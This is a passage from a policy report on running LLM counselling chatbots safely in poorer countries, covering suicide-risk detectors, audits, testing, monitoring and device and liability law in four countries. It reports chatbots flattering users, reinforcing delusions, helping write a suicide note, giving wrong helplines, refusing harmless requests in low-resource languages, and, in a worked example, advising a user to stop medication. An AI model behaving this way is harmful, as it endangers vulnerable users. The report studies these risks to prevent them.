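Before fine-tuning, the Arabic model flagged no calls as high-risk, yet it was right 70% of the time because 70% of the calls were not high-risk. In a service where one user in 500 is in danger, a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.8% accurate. Buyers therefore need to know what share of dangerous cases a detector finds and how many false alarms it raises.

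The two fine-tuned models differ by four high-risk calls, which could easily be chance. Still, translating first did not visibly worsen the results, so a service in another language could try it before paying for a large local training set. Using a cheaper model looks riskier, since an Arabic-specialist model with eight billion weights found only 6 of the 18 high-risk calls from the untranslated text.

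Milder cases were harder to distinguish from other calls. Both fine-tuned models found about three quarters of the calls in which the caller expressed a wish to be dead or vague thoughts of suicide, but they also flagged about a quarter of the rest. Ma and colleagues suggest that such talk sounds much like the general distress common in calls to the helpline.

The models learned to copy the operators' judgement, and nobody knows which callers went on to harm themselves. All such tools share this limit. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, based partly on a March 2026 workshop with companies and clinicians, notes that any assessment is a poor predictor of actual suicide or self-harm. A service can use a detector to help decide whose conversation a human reads first, but it should never take the absence of an alarm as proof that someone is safe.

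### The arithmetic of alarms

Ma and colleagues advise helplines to estimate how many extra reviews a detector will create each week before they launch it. Suppose a service has 100,000 users a week, of whom 200 are in acute danger. If its detector catches 90% of those 200 and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else, it will raise 180 true alarms and 1,996 false ones, and miss 20 people in danger. If a trained reviewer needs 15 minutes to read each flagged conversation and decide what to do, the reviews will take 544 hours a week. That is full-time work for about 14 people, or 16 after allowing for leave and holidays.

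Only one alarm in 12 is real, so reviewers may start to skim the conversations. The next table is for a different detector, with everything else the same.

| Detector | True alarms | False alarms | People missed | Review hours a week | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 2% | 180 | 1,996 | 20 | 544 | 14 |
| More sensitive: catches 99%, wrongly flags 10% | 198 | 9,980 | 2 | 2,545 | 64 |
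| First detector plus an automatic second check that drops 75% of false alarms and 5% of true ones | 171 | 499 | 29 | 168 | 4 |
| Error rates of the English-translation model in Lebanon | 178 | 14,257 | 22 | 3,609 | 90 |

The Lebanese row is too pessimistic for a general counselling service, because the 42 callers without high risk were still distressed enough to ring a suicide helpline, and most chatbot users would be easier to rule out. But it shows why a detector that performs well on 60 helpline calls may flag more people than the staff of a mass service can handle.

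The second check requires ten fewer reviewers but misses nine more people. An operator with only four reviewers may still be right to choose it, because four people facing 2,176 alarms would leave most of them unread. The operator should know about the additional missed people when making that choice, and someone with clinical responsibility should sign off on it.

The share of users in danger matters as much as the detector. If 2,000 of the 100,000 were in danger, the first detector would raise 1,800 true alarms and 1,960 false ones, so nearly half of its alarms would be real. A service advertised for sleep or worry will have a lower share of users in danger than one advertised for depression, so its reviewers will spend more time on false alarms for each person they find.

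In the worked example, 288,000 people use the AI in a year. If each uses it for eight weeks, about 44,000 use it in a typical week, and the first detector would need six reviewers. They would be far fewer than the 86 counsellors who take escalated users, but they need enough clinical judgement to decide whether a stranger is in danger, and the country has only about 40 psychologists. Review would therefore also draw on scarce clinical staff, including overnight. Keeping even one person on duty around the clock takes more than four full-time staff.

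### What a clean record can show

The best figures from a live LLM counsellor come from the United States, where Slingshot AI runs an app called Ash. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 305 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety over 7,493 sessions with Ash. The app's detector flagged 76 sessions (1.02%). Clinicians read all 76 and agreed that each contained a possible crisis and that the app had responded correctly. They also checked 1,200 randomly chosen sessions for missed crises and found none.

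This result is much better than the one calculated above, with no false alarms. But the researchers had excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, psychosis or severe addiction, so the users it is most important to detect were mostly absent. Two of the four researchers work for Slingshot AI.

Even if a check of 1,200 sessions finds no missed crises, the remaining sessions may contain some. If a serious event happens to a share *p* of users, the chance that it happens to none of *n* users is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*. So if none of *n* users has come to harm, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in *n*, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

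For 1,200 sessions, this gives 1 in 400. At that rate, the detector would have caught 76 crisis sessions and missed about 19, so it could have been finding only 80% of them.

A larger group gives a more precise estimate, but it can still miss rare harms. If 982 people, half the enrolment of the Mexican trial, used a service and none had a serious event, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 330, or some 870 of the 288,000 users in the example. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, an operator needs about 30,000 users with no serious events. The trial of STARS in Jordan recorded no adverse events, but about 170 people used the chatbot, so under the rule the true rate could be as high as 1 in 57.

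The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed an event, which a service without follow-up often would not.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), a later and much larger audit of Ash, covered 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share them. An LLM judge read every conversation four times and marked possible mentions of suicide or self-harm. Clinical psychologists then read the conversations that the judge had marked but the app's own detector had not. They found three mentions of self-injury where the app had not given crisis information, but no such cases of suicide risk.

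No psychologist saw veiled remarks that both the judge and the detector missed, so the researchers, four of whom work for Slingshot AI, call their failure rate a lower bound. The researchers also counted it as a success when the user received crisis information, such as the number of the American crisis line, which is only the second step in getting help. An American who calls that line will usually reach someone, but those running a service in another country can't assume the same for their users.

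### Replies and helpline numbers

*Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (2025) argues that the first reply in a crisis is sometimes the only chance to make a person safe.

Leading models now encourage suicide or reinforce delusions far less often than their predecessors, according to *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (Axios, 2026). Transluce, a San Francisco non-profit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots* reports that the test covered 77 model versions, and that earlier studies had found older models reinforcing delusions in up to 82% of simulated conversations. A charity that runs an old or small model to save money may not get this improvement.

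Transluce also found that helpful and harmful content increasingly appear in the same reply. A model may urge a user to seek support and then help with the farewell note the user requested. A tester who only checks that the reply mentions a helpline would pass such a reply.

Chatbots often give the wrong helpline number. Researchers in Poland tested mental health chatbots with a simulated suicidal crisis. According to Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*, most gave American emergency numbers, and only just over half gave the right one after the researchers added a location. A review, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, reports that none of 29 commercial chatbots, apparently in the same test, gave an adequate reply. In a RAND study described by PsyPost, ChatGPT kept referring people to an outdated number for the American crisis line.

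The help an LLM offers can also depend on the language of the conversation. *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) compares replies from Claude, Anthropic's LLM, to the same request for emotional support in six languages. All six replies asked about self-harm and recommended professional help, but only the German one gave a helpline's name and number. The test used a single prompt, so it can't show how often this problem occurs.

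*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), a broader test in 12 South Asian languages, found that the same prompts led to matching safety judgements only 12.8% of the time. Some models refused harmless requests in languages with little training data, and others let unsafe answers through. If the figure counts only prompts on which all 12 languages agreed, it is a strict measure. Even if each language independently gave the usual judgement 85% of the time, all 12 would agree on only 14% of prompts. The test also covered safety in general, including politics, rather than crisis counselling. It is still good evidence that passing a safety test in English or Hindi does not show that a service is safe in Odia.

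An operator can correct the phone numbers without a better model. Ordinary software can look up the right number in a list that staff maintain for each country and district, and insert it into the reply. Staff can call every number once a month to check it. The service should ask for the user's location at registration, so that nobody has to type it during a crisis.

There is more dispute about what else the reply should contain. Wojciech Pichowicz, one of the Polish researchers, told Science in Poland that a chatbot should say outright that it cannot help and that the user must seek professional help immediately. This is clear and stops people from mistaking a chatbot for an emergency service, but some will take it as rejection. The advice works best where people can quickly reach professional help by phone. Elsewhere, ending the conversation may leave the person with nobody, so it seems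 better for the chatbot to keep talking, ask simple questions about safety and keep the person company while staff try to reach them.

### Handing over where there is nobody to call

Sahar, a chat line in Israel, a high-income country, is a good example of a staffed handover. It handles more than 50,000 conversations a year in Hebrew and Arabic. Astrin, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, explain that clinicians train its volunteers and that therapists advise them on every shift. After each chat, the volunteer records whether the person showed no suicide risk, some risk, or immediate danger. About 17% of the Hebrew chats and 9.5% of the Arabic ones carried some risk.

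Even at this service, counsellors often handle several chats at once, which slows their replies, and some people leave before getting an answer. Astrin and colleagues fine-tuned LLMs on Sahar's best conversations to suggest replies, which the counsellor can use or ignore. Such suggestions might help a helpline in a poorer country answer more people, though the researchers have only compared them with what counsellors actually wrote.

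In much of the world there is no such line, no ambulance that will come in time, and no clinic open at night. An operator then has to build the handover out of whatever exists:

- **Its own staff.** A chatbot called VickyBot, described in *Persuasive chatbot-based interventions for depression*, alerts the research team when a user reports suicidal thoughts on the PHQ-9 or in conversation. It also gives the user emergency numbers and the locations of nearby hospitals. The service has to pay someone to answer those alerts day and night.
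- **Lay counsellors already in the area.** Where a programme like the Friendship Bench already has experienced staff on call, a chatbot's reviewers could ring the same people, who can visit.
- **A person the user chose at registration.** A sister can arrive sooner than any official. But a relative may also be the cause of the distress, so the service should ask users to name someone they trust and let them change the name.
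- **A named nurse or doctor at the nearest hospital.** The operator has to agree this before launch, including who pays for transport.

Users may refuse all of these. Partnership on AI reports that some people do not want to be referred to a human and prefer to keep talking to the AI. Asking users for consent to phone them is easier at registration than in a crisis. The service should also explain at registration when it would call without asking.

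Some districts will have none of these. One argument for opening there anyway is that people in danger already talk to general-purpose chatbots, and a counselling service with a detector is safer. The argument against is that a service which presents itself as a counsellor invites people to disclose suicidal thoughts and then can do nothing about them. A sensible compromise is to offer scripted lessons on sleep and stress everywhere, and to allow open-ended conversation in each district once it has a tested handover.

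Follow-up takes less time than reviewing alarms. Two 15-minute calls to each of the 180 people in the example would take 90 hours a week, the work of a little over two full-time staff. The calls provide the only evidence that the earlier steps worked, so a service should publish the share of true alarms in which a human reached the person within a day.

### Flattery, delusions and dependence

A chatbot can also harm people who were never in immediate danger. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) gathered 119 articles and counted 22 types of harm in the 32 that discussed risks in general. Most of the evidence is weaker than a reader might expect from that number.

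Sycophancy is an LLM's tendency to agree with the user. If a depressed man writes that all his colleagues despise him, a counsellor should ask him why he thinks so. A model that agrees with him undermines the main exercise of CBT, which is to question such thoughts. The tendency is well known, but Diel and colleagues found no research on how it affects users' symptoms.

Chatbots' tendency to agree with users could be more dangerous when the user has delusions, because a person losing touch with reality may treat the agreement as confirmation. Six of the seven articles on this were theoretical. The seventh used simulated users and found that chatbots reinforced subtly expressed delusions more than obvious ones. *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, describes a newer test of nine chatbots, in which simulated users with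 psychosis or mania received the most worrying replies.

*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) cites an estimate by OpenAI that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, 70 of the 100,000 weekly users in the example would show such signs. The estimate doesn't show that the chatbot caused them. A service for mild depression should screen for psychosis at registration and again later, because an episode can begin after a user joins.

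Researchers have studied emotional dependence most, in 36 articles, but 19 of these measured dependence and mental health only once, so they can't show whether chatbots make people lonely or lonely people turn to chatbots. One study followed 3,843 adolescents and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence, but not the reverse. In a randomised trial with 981 participants, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the differences researchers introduced between the groups had no significant effect.

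The intended users of a counselling service are therefore the people most likely to become dependent on it, so its managers should be careful about treating heavy use as success. Participants in the Ash pilot used it for nine hours on average. Hull and colleagues present this as high engagement, but some of those participants could have stopped talking to their friends.

Diel and colleagues deliberately left out studies of benefits, so the review can't show that chatbots do more harm than good. They also point out that most tests assess what a chatbot writes, not what happens to the reader, who may ignore a bad reply.

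The only clinical report from an African country concerns a small clinic in Ibadan, Nigeria. In *AI-Related Stress and Suicidal Tendencies in a Primary Care Cohort* (Lindo, 2026), clinicians put questions about technology to 28 patients with anxiety, depression or stress. Twelve described distress related to AI, seven of them after talking to a chatbot. Three said their suicidal thoughts had got worse after exchanges in which the chatbot seemed to dismiss or reject them.

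Three of 12 is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from 9% to 53%. That range applies only to people who were already patients and already distressed by AI. People whom a chatbot had comforted had less reason to come to the clinic. Suicidal thoughts also often get worse during depression, and patients may blame the last thing that upset them. The audit doesn't name the chatbots or count how many people in Ibadan use them, so it can't show how common the problem is. But three cases are enough to show that users may take a clumsy reply as rejection, and that clinicians should ask patients about chatbots.

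### Testing before release

Developers of counselling chatbots have done little testing for harm. *Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 systems and found that none of the studies had systematically checked safety with high-risk users. Only three mentioned possible harms, all briefly.

A useful set of test cases includes plain statements of intent, the indirect local expressions that counsellors have supplied, and harmless remarks that sound alarming, such as a joke about dying of embarrassment. Testers need the harmless remarks to estimate how often the model raises false alarms.

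The next step is to have an LLM play the user in long conversations, because replies tend to get worse as a chat goes on. In the test that Becker's Behavioral Health describes, researchers made 30 characters by combining five conditions, including depression and psychosis, with six purposes a user might have. The characters held 810 conversations of up to ten turns, and the researchers scored the replies on 13 kinds of risk. An operator could repeat this test with local characters in a few weeks.

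Simulated users behave in a more orderly way than real ones. Transluce made its simulated users more lifelike by using anonymised patterns from real chats, supplied by OpenAI and Anthropic. DelusionEval, a test by Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), uses real messages. It gives a model the earlier messages of people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, then examines the model's next reply. Few LMIC services will have such transcripts at first, but helplines might share some with the callers' consent.

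Clinicians should then rate the replies without knowing which version wrote them. At least two should rate each reply so the operator can see how often they disagree. An LLM can sort the replies first. *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* reports that an LLM judge that reasoned from counselling principles agreed with experts more closely than existing automatic methods did. Clinicians should still read every reply about suicide or self-harm themselves, because the AI judge in the Bangla study performed worst on those.

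By the rule of three, if 300 test conversations produce no dangerous reply, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. Running 30 test messages 100 times each gives 3,000 replies and can reveal occasional faults, but it covers only 30 situations.

Testers also have to test the whole service, from the model to the human who responds. Stamatis and colleagues gave published test questions to Ash's model without its separate detector, and the model answered suicide-related questions directly 11% of the time, far worse than anything they found in real conversations. Real users seldom write like test questions, and the live app had a second safeguard. Testing the model alone can therefore make a service look more dangerous than it is, or safer than it is if the handover to a human fails. Before launch, staff should send disguised test alarms at night and on public holidays and time how long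 a human takes to respond.

### Monitoring and stopping

After launch, staff need more than a random sample of conversations to find the people the detector missed. In the example, the 20 missed people are among 97,824 users without an alarm, so a reviewer would have to read about 4,900 users' conversations, on average, to find one. Staff can search more efficiently by also reviewing conversations that scored just below the alarm threshold, and those of users whose questionnaire scores have risen sharply or who stopped writing in the middle of a difficult exchange.

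When the model or the prompt changes, staff can run the old and new versions on the same test cases, including those the old version passed, and compare the results. Each failure in real use should become a new test case, with personal details removed. If the supplier of a hosted model retires a version at short notice, the operator needs enough time and money to test the replacement before using it.

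Worsening symptoms are common enough to track in a service of ordinary size. In the Ash pilot, five of the 218 people who answered at six weeks had worse depression scores. The other 87 did not answer, and some may have left because they felt worse, so the operator should phone a sample of people who stop using the service.

The operator should decide before launch what would make it stop the service, because by the time something goes wrong it will have funders, users and a reputation to protect. The thresholds below are illustrative.

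| Event | Action |
|---|---|
| A reviewer confirms that one reply encouraged self-harm | Switch all users to scripted replies the same day, and investigate |
| More than 5% of urgent alarms wait over an hour for a human | Stop accepting new users until the delay falls |
| The helpline fails to answer two of ten test calls in a week | Put the service's own staff on call, or close free conversation in that area |
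| A new model version fails a crisis test that the old one passed | Keep the old version |
| A user dies by suicide or attempts it | Preserve the conversation, support the family, review the case independently, and make any report the law requires |

A clinician who has no stake in the number of users should have the power to apply these rules.

Closing the service can cause harm. Diel and colleagues describe interviews with 58 users of Soulmate, an AI companion that its owners shut down. Many spoke of the loss as if someone had died. People may be less attached to an AI counsellor than to a companion, but some will depend on it, and a few will be in danger on the day it closes. Before closing the service, an operator should replace free conversation with scripted messages, tell users the date and the reason, and have staff phone everyone who recently set off a true alarm.

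## Getting legal permission and settling who is responsible

Before launching a counselling service, the operator should know which authority to inform if a user comes to harm, who may read the conversation and who might have to pay. It first needs to establish whether the service is a medical device or a "wellness" product, then whether the law reserves therapy for licensed people, what rules apply to storing health conversations, and who is liable for bad advice. The answers below are for India, South Africa, Kenya and Brazil in late 2026. Lawmakers wrote most of the relevant laws before LLM counsellors existed, so many answers depend on interpretation, and an operator should confirm them with each regulator in writing.

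### Medical device or wellness product

All four countries classify software by its intended use, meaning what its maker says it is for. India has the most detailed test. Its drug regulator, the Central Drugs Standard Control Organization (CDSCO), released final guidance on 21 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. Under CDSCO's *Guidance Document on Medical Device Software* (2026), software is a medical device if it is intended to diagnose, prevent, monitor, treat or alleviate a disease or disorder. Software that only encourages general health is a wellness product, which the device rules do not cover. Its maker may claim that it improves general health but may not refer to any disease or disorder.

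CDSCO judges a product's intended use by its advertisements and website as well as its instructions. A charity that advertises "help with depression" is therefore offering a medical device, while one that advertises "help with sleep and worry" may not be, even if both use the same model and prompt. The closest example in the guidance is a coaching platform meant to slow the progression of type 2 diabetes, which counts as a device. A service that gives users a PHQ-9 and tells them they may have depression is screening for a disorder, so it would probably lose the wellness exemption however it is advertised.

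The wording that may attract reluctant users also puts the service outside the regulator's oversight, which creates an awkward incentive to use it. South African officials want to close this loophole. Bilal Mateen of PATH, which is helping to write the rules, said in Axios' *AI therapy is booming* (2026) that companies would have to show that their tools improve mental health, and to track and respond to harm, rather than avoid oversight by using a "well-being" label.

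India sorts medical devices into four classes, from A (lowest risk) to D (highest). For software that works without special hardware, the class depends on how serious the condition is and what the software does about it.

| Condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software guides the next step in care | Software only informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | D | C | B |
| Serious | C | B | A |
| Not serious | B | A | A |

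An LLM counsellor that treats moderate depression seems to belong in class C. But CDSCO says software for a serious condition may count as software for a critical one if untrained people use it without support from specialised professionals, so an LLM counsellor working alone could be in class D. Weekly calls from a helper with five days' training would probably not change this, though an actively involved clinical supervisor might. A tool that only gives lay counsellors background information could be in class A or B. The role the operator gives the AI therefore also largely determines how much paperwork the operator has to do. CDSCO makes the final decision on the class, and an operator whose product is not on its published list can apply for a ruling.

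In South Africa, the maker or importer decides whether a product is a medical device and proposes a class, but the South African Health Products Regulatory Authority (SAHPRA) makes the final decision on the class. Under SAHPRA's *Regulatory Requirements of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), a general-purpose LLM is not a device, but it becomes one when someone adapts it to a medical purpose, for instance with an instruction prompt. A small charity that adapts an LLM in this way can therefore become a device manufacturer without realising it.

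Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board applies its general medical device rules to software intended for treatment. Brazil's health regulator, ANVISA, has had a specific rule for medical software since 2022 (RDC 657). It exempts wellness software, but a service that promises to treat depression counts as a medical device, as it does in Kenya. The Brazilian rule has no separate provision for generative AI.

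### What a device licence involves

In India, if the national regulator, CDSCO, has never approved a similar product, the software is "investigational" and the operator needs permission before testing it on people. The operator then needs permission to make or import the product, and finally a licence to sell or distribute it. State authorities license the manufacture of class A and B devices, while CDSCO licenses the manufacture of class C and D devices and all imports. Basic class A software needs only registration.

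CDSCO can waive the clinical study when it is satisfied with the existing data and there is no reason to expect the product to perform differently in Indians. This is hard to show for an LLM counsellor, because LLMs' safety judgements vary so much between Indian languages. The guidance also tells manufacturers to consider interface language, operators' training and the limits of local facilities.

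South Africa has strict written requirements, but its regulator, SAHPRA, has not yet begun to register individual devices. A company that imports, makes and markets one needs an establishment licence, which covers the company and lists its products. No official has to examine a counselling chatbot as closely as a new medicine. This gap already affects ordinary devices. Spotlight's *Medical devices aren’t regulated in SA, but that is set to change* (2025) reports that people with diabetes faced life-threatening situations after glucose monitors gave inaccurate readings.

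For class C and D devices, SAHPRA also wants evidence of approval by one of six foreign authorities, including those of the United States, Europe and Brazil, or prequalification by WHO. This saves SAHPRA, a small agency, from repeating work, but it suits imported products better than local ones. A South African charity that builds an LLM counsellor in isiZulu has no reason to seek American approval first, yet it might need foreign approval or WHO prequalification to launch at home. Approval abroad doesn't guarantee acceptance, because SAHPRA's *Medical Devices Reliance Guideline* (2026) lets the agency ask for more information about a device's safety, quality and performance.

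An imported tool can enter a country through a local distributor. ITWeb's *Netcare submits AI clinical algorithm for approval* (2026) describes how Netcare, a South African hospital group, tested a German company's algorithm that predicts when patients will deteriorate, then applied to the national regulator, SAHPRA, to become its local distributor. A foreign LLM counsellor could take the same route, and users would then have a South African company to complain to.

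LLMs are harder to license than an algorithm of this kind. Regulators expect a manufacturer to document every component, but LLM companies rarely disclose their training data or design. SAHPRA treats a third-party LLM inside a medical product as software of unknown provenance, and as of September 2025 it had seen no evidence of a supplier meeting the documentation requirements. An LLM's replies also vary, so testers can only estimate how often it goes wrong. SAHPRA tells applicants who can't meet a requirement to ask whether the best available information will do. This is reasonable, but it leaves much to the judgement of individual officials.

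Approval also applies to a particular version. SAHPRA advises manufacturers to lock the algorithm when they get their licence and not to make major changes without notifying it. In India, a change that may affect safety or clinical performance needs validation and regulatory approval. An operator that rents a hosted model can't fully comply, because the supplier may withdraw the version. This is a legal reason to prefer an open-weight model, or at least a contract that guarantees notice before the version is withdrawn.

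### Who may offer therapy

Professional licensing laws apply to people. Kenya's Counsellors and Psychologists Act of 2014 requires both professions to register with a board before practising. A 1962 Brazilian law reserves certain uses of psychological methods, including psychological diagnosis, for psychologists, and the Federal Council of Psychology regulates their online work. India registers clinical psychologists, and a 2021 law extends registration to other psychologists and counsellors, though states have been slow to carry it out. India's Mental Healthcare Act of 2017 regulates places that admit patients and the professionals who treat them, and chatbots do not fall into either category.

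Software can't hold a licence or be held legally responsible for practising without one, but the charity that runs it and the charity's managers can be held responsible. If the charity advertises "therapy with an AI psychologist", a professional board could reasonably accuse it of offering a service it has no right to offer. Terms such as "self-help programme" are safer if they are accurate. Changing the label won't help much if the software still diagnoses users and plans their treatment.

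South Africa's Health Professions Council (HPCSA) has gone further than the other professional bodies. Its *Updated Ethical Guidelines* announces Booklet 20, on the use of AI in health care. Under the booklet, AI may support clinical judgement but never replace it, and the practitioner remains accountable. A psychologist who uses AI to prepare for sessions can comply easily, but one who supervises an LLM counsellor working alone, and reads 2% of its conversations, would struggle to argue that the model only supports her judgement. The HPCSA has no power over the company that made the model or over a charity that employs no registered practitioner, so a charity that takes the precaution of putting a psychologist in charge faces stricter rules than one that doesn't.

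### Consent and servers abroad

A counselling conversation is health data, and with a hosted model each message usually leaves the country. South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act allows this on several grounds, the most practical being a contract that binds the foreign company to protections similar to South Africa's. The Act also restricts fully automated decisions that substantially affect a person. Software deciding that a suicidal user doesn't need a human could be such a decision, which is another reason to have people review alarms.

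Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 allows only a health care provider, someone working under a provider's responsibility, or a person bound by professional secrecy to process health data. A technology charity would therefore need a clinic as a partner. Sending sensitive data abroad requires the user's consent and confirmed safeguards. Under regulations from 2021, organisations that provide primary or secondary health care using personal data must keep at least one copy of that data in Kenya.

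India is replacing its data protection rules. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Enforcement of the DPDP Act and Notification of the DPDP Rules* reports that the government is bringing the Digital Personal Data Protection Act into force in stages from November 2025, with the main duties starting in mid-May 2027. These include the rules on notice, consent, breach reporting and transfers abroad, according to Hogan Lovells' *India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 brought into force*. Using children's data will require verifiable parental consent, a serious obstacle for teenagers who want help because of trouble at home. Until May 2027, the rules from 2011 apply. They treat mental health information as sensitive and require written consent.

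The new Indian rules permit transfers abroad, but the government may add conditions, and large data holders will have to store some categories of data in India, according to Stocktwits' *Government notifies DPDP rules, sets 18-month roadmap for data protection regime* (2025). So an operator can't yet be sure that a service sending every message to a foreign company will remain lawful. CDSCO also expects applicants for a device licence to disclose whether a cloud service runs on government-approved servers.

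Brazil's General Data Protection Law classifies health data as sensitive and usually requires specific, prominent consent to use it, with exceptions for care by health professionals and services. In 2024 the data protection authority published standard contract clauses for sending data abroad, so small operators don't have to draft their own.

Consent means little if users don't understand what they are agreeing to. A WhatsApp service could send a few short messages before the first conversation. These should explain that the counsellor is a computer program, name the company and country that will receive what users write, and say that staff may read some conversations. Users who refuse to let the operator train a model on their conversations should still have access to counselling.

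Users' right to delete their conversations can conflict with an operator's need for evidence after an incident. The operator could delete ordinary conversations on request, but encrypt those that set off an alarm and keep them for a fixed period. It would explain this to users when they register. A lawyer would have to check the period for each country.

### The four countries compared

The table summarises the position. "No rule" means that the country relies on its general laws.

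| Question | India | South Africa | Kenya | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the service is a device? | The maker's stated purpose, with the class confirmed by CDSCO | The maker or importer first, then SAHPRA on the class | Pharmacy and Poisons Board, under general device rules | ANVISA, under its 2022 software rule |
| Must the regulator approve the product before launch? | Yes, though the simplest class A software only registers | Not yet; SAHPRA licenses the company | Yes, for devices; no separate route for LLMs | Notification for low-risk devices, registration for high-risk ones; no separate route for LLMs |
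| May software offer therapy without a licensed person? | No rule | No rule for software; clinicians must follow Booklet 20 | No rule for software; human counsellors must register | No rule for software; psychologists must follow their council's rules |
| May health conversations go abroad? | Yes, with conditions; new duties from May 2027 | Yes, usually under a binding contract | Yes, with consent and safeguards; a copy may have to stay in Kenya | Yes, for example under standard contract clauses |
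| Who is liable for harmful AI advice? | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule; the Senate passed a general AI bill in December 2024 |

### When a user is harmed

Suppose a charity in Johannesburg launches a free counsellor on WhatsApp, using its own prompt and a hosted model owned by an American company. A psychologist on the charity's staff reads a sample of the conversations. A 24-year-old woman with depression tells the counsellor that her tablets make her tired, and it replies that many people manage without them. She stops taking them, and three weeks later she attempts suicide and survives, without the service's detector having raised an alarm.

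The charity faces the most legal risk. Its prompt gave the model a medical purpose, so on SAHPRA's reasoning the service is a medical device and the charity is its manufacturer. The charity should have had an establishment licence, and it must report the incident. SAHPRA also wants reports of events that could have caused harm but did not, so the charity should have reported any earlier, similar reply that a reviewer caught in time.

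If the woman sues for negligence, she has to show that a reasonable operator would have prevented such a reply and that the reply caused her injury. The first may be easy to show if the charity never tested what its counsellor says about medicines. Causation is harder to show because depression can worsen without bad advice, and she might have stopped the tablets anyway. The main evidence for both sides would be the transcript, along with the exact prompt and model version in use that day. Without access to these records, the operator can't defend itself and the victim may have no case.

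The American company has no contract with the woman, and its contract with the charity probably limits what it has to pay. Suppliers' terms often prohibit medical advice without a qualified professional, so the company could argue that the charity misused the product. South Africa's Consumer Protection Act makes producers, importers and distributors of defective goods liable without proof of negligence, and its definition of goods includes software. It is uncertain whether the Act covers a reply that a model on a foreign server generated for a free service. Even if the woman won, she would have to enforce the judgment in the United States.

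The psychologist may have to answer to the Health Professions Council of South Africa (HPCSA), although she never saw the conversation and could not inspect the model. She is the only person in the chain who can lose a licence. This gives the public some protection, but it is hardly fair to her if her employer gave her ten hours a week to supervise 20,000 users. Sensible clinicians will refuse such posts unless the contract limits the number of users per supervisor and lets them stop the service.

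Meta only carried the messages, so the woman is unlikely to have a good claim against it. A charity should still get Meta's current position on chatbots in writing before building on WhatsApp, because in October 2025 Meta announced that, from January 2026, AI developers could not use WhatsApp's business platform to offer a chatbot as their main service. Competition authorities in several places, including Brazil, challenged the change.

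If the charity had sent the woman's messages abroad without a proper contract, she could claim under South Africa's data protection law for any loss this caused, without proving negligence. She might find this claim easier to win than one about the advice that harmed her, but it would not pay for her time in hospital.

The outcome could differ elsewhere. India's Consumer Protection Act of 2019 excludes free services, so an Indian user of one would probably need to bring an ordinary negligence claim. Brazil's consumer code makes providers of paid services liable without proof of fault. Brazilian courts have extended this to some services that earn money indirectly, but it is unclear whether it would cover a charity funded by donations. A Kenyan user could sue for negligence, and could also seek compensation if the operator had broken the data protection law.

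An operator can settle some of this by contract. It should ask the model supplier for notice before a version changes, quick access to records after an incident, and an agreement to resolve disputes in the country where the users live. A small charity is unlikely to get these terms from a large company, so a health ministry or a group of charities should negotiate for many services together. The operator also needs insurance and a named person who is responsible for the service. If it runs an open-weight model itself, it carries nearly all of the responsibility because there is no supplier to share it.

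### SAHPRA's plan for live monitoring

SAHPRA wants to find out about replies like this one much earlier. In January 2026 its chief operations officer, Christelna Reynecke, told The Guardian that she wanted a monitoring system that could identify "risky" outputs from generative AI tools in real time. She argued that a regulator that learns of a problem too late may already have put other patients at risk.

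The plan addresses a real weakness, because a device regulator normally waits for reports, and an LLM counsellor can give the same bad advice to thousands of people in a day. But a regulator that reads conversations as they happen would hold every user's most private thoughts, and its staff would have to deal with false alarms. Operators could instead run detectors that SAHPRA has tested, then send it weekly counts and an immediate report of each serious failure. This would be slower than real-time monitoring, but no government agency would have to store the conversations.

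The plan is part of a programme called CARE MH, which SAHPRA's *South Africa, PATH, and Wellcome launch world’s first AI framework* (2025) announced at the G20 Social Summit in Johannesburg. The partners launched a programme to write the framework, not a finished framework as the title suggests. The framework will set out how developers must evaluate AI tools for safety, inclusivity and effectiveness before they can enter the market. Wellcome is funding the programme, and the programme's advisers include Britain's medicines regulator, the African Health Research Institute and several universities. The partners hope other African countries will use the framework.

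A shared framework would help countries whose regulators have no AI specialists. But the arrangement creates a conflict of interest. PATH is helping to write the rules and is also testing how LLMs can support primary care, according to Axios. Its experts contributed to SAHPRA's guidance of September 2025, and SAHPRA received comments on that document from Apple and Roche through their networks. Regulators commonly consult those they regulate, and PATH has knowledge that SAHPRA needs. SAHPRA should still publish the comments it receives and include patients and counsellors among its advisers.

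Olorunju (2026) argues in *Why South Africa needs a constitutional approach to AI regulation* that the country's wait-and-see approach has exposed citizens to bias, deepfakes and data theft. South Africa already has constitutional bodies and regulators for each sector, so the question is whether they will get the means to oversee AI. That seems right for counselling, where SAHPRA has detailed guidance but has yet to start registering devices. Richer countries are still experimenting too. Britain announced a test scheme for mental health AI on 23 November 2026, in MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026).

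### What WHO asks of governments

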